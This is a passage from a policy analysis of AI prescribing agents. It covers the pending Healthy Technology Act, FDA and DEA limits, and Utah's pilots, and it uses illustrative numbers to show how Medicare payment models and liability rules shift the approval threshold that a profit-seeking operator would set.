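No published study seems to have measured wrongful approvals before and after the 2025 changes. Sales figures wouldn't show whether wrongful approvals fell, because demand for weight-loss drugs has also changed. Researchers could send British pharmacies matched pairs of patients, one eligible and one not, and see whether the new checks stop the ineligible patient without turning away the eligible one.

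### Whether an AI may prescribe

Federal law lets licensed practitioners prescribe drugs but is unclear on whether software can qualify as a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorized it as a medical device. Congress has not passed the bill, which will otherwise lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

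FDA review would provide an outside judgment on the system before patients use it, which Utah's pilots lack. Device makers also generally need the FDA's agreement for significant changes, either when they make the change or in a plan approved in advance. This requirement could apply if a company made its agent more lenient after a cautious first year. But the FDA reviews safety and effectiveness, not how companies make money. The bill doesn't restrict that either, so a company that sells subscriptions could run an approved agent.

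The bill alone also would not let AI prescribe stimulants. It would amend the law on drugs and devices, but prescribing controlled substances such as stimulants requires a separate DEA registration, and under the new telemedicine rule, only clinicians can get special registrations.

For now, the FDA has left AI prescribing to the states. It exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for the advice themselves. An agent that prescribes without a clinician does not fit that exemption well, but the Associated Press reported that federal regulators have signaled they don't plan to intervene in Utah. A state that wants to attract AI companies therefore sets their safety test and decides whether they have passed.

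### How Medicare's payments could move the threshold

Medicare's next payment decisions may matter more to AI companies than any of these rules. In November 2026 CMS issued an eight-page roadmap for AI in clinical care. CMS proposes paying for outcomes when AI helps with chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). AI would start with lower-risk uses and get more autonomy if the evidence supports it.

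One way to pay for medical AI would be ACCESS, a 10-year program that already pays digital health companies for patients' results instead of for services. CMS extended it to more chronic conditions in September (Landi 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). Medicare has also begun to recognize software as a medical service it can pay for, though officials are still working out what such services are worth.

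The unit of payment affects how readily an agent should approve a request if its operator wants to maximize profit. Suppose that the operator bears 5% of the cost of both kinds of error, which is $50 for a wrongful refusal and $450 for a wrongful approval. If an approval also brings in R dollars, the operator gains from approving whenever

p > (450 − R) / 500.

For a payment that depends on the patient getting better, R applies only to appropriate approvals, and the threshold becomes 450 / (500 + R). These are illustrative results:

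| How Medicare pays | What an approval adds | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One fee per decision, whatever the answer | Nothing | 0.90 |
| $10 per use, and approved patients return 11 more times | $110 | 0.68 |
| $10 a month per patient, and refused patients leave a year sooner | $120 | 0.66 |
| A fixed sum per patient, who stays either way, and approval requires $20 of follow-up | −$20 | 0.94 |
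| $100 if the patient truly benefits | $100, for appropriate approvals only | 0.75 |
| $100 if a measurement improves, even if the drug is unsuitable | $100 | 0.70 |

An operator paid $10 per use, whether it approves or refuses the request, still earns more by approving, because approved patients come back for renewals. This incentive would be stronger if Medicare kept paying rates based on doctors' labor for services that now need much less of it, a possibility Bettelheim raises.

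Payment per patient can encourage an operator to approve requests or to refuse them. When patients can easily leave, it resembles a telehealth subscription. But an operator whose patients can't easily leave saves money by doing less for them, and refusing is often cheaper than treating.

Payment for outcomes is the most promising of the three, but it makes the operator too lenient if Medicare rewards benefits and ignores harms. A blood-pressure drug can improve an elderly patient's reading and also make her dizzy enough to fall. In the example, replacing the $100 reward with $10 for each approved patient who benefits and a $90 deduction for each one harmed would restore the threshold to 0.9. But Medicare would have to detect the harms, and some take years to appear. Paying for outcomes also works badly where the only measure is what patients report, because someone who wanted a stimulant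 has a reason to say it is helping.

The roadmap's safety standard for AI is "better than today". CMS argues that existing care also has risks, including delays, uneven quality and preventable mistakes. This is a reasonable answer to critics who compare AI with perfect care, but the standard is easy to meet where doctors already approve too much. An agent that prescribed antibiotics in half of its telemedicine visits for respiratory infections would meet it if compared with the 66% rate that researchers found in 2018. Included Health's clinicians prescribed them in only 14.8% of visits, though for a narrower group of conditions. A fair comparison would count both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and include the best current practice as well as the average.

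### Who pays for a wrongful approval

When a doctor signs a prescription, a patient harmed by it can sue the doctor and often the practice. If an AI agent approves the prescription instead, the patient might sue the operator, the doctor named on the prescription or the developer of the underlying model, and courts have had little chance to rule on how to divide liability among them. Bettelheim lists liability among the questions that paying for more automation could raise.

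The answer changes the operator's threshold. In the original subscription example, the threshold was 0.80 with three months of fees at stake. It would drop to 0.60 if a doctor bore half of the operator's share of the harm.

Shifting liability to a doctor can still protect patients if the doctor reviews each request, because the risk gives the doctor a reason to refuse. It does little to protect them once the doctor sees only a 5–10% sample afterward, as in the last phase of Utah's pilot with Doctronic. The operator would then control the approval threshold while someone else paid for part of its mistakes. Utah's ban on broad disclaimers of liability prevents the worst version of this arrangement.

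To win a lawsuit, even when the operator is fully liable, a patient has to discover the harm, show that the drug caused it and persuade a court that a careful gatekeeper would have refused. The agent's logs could provide much of that evidence, since they record the questions it asked, the information it had and why it approved the request. Doctronic already has to keep such logs for the state, and a law could require every operator to keep them and give patients access to their own.
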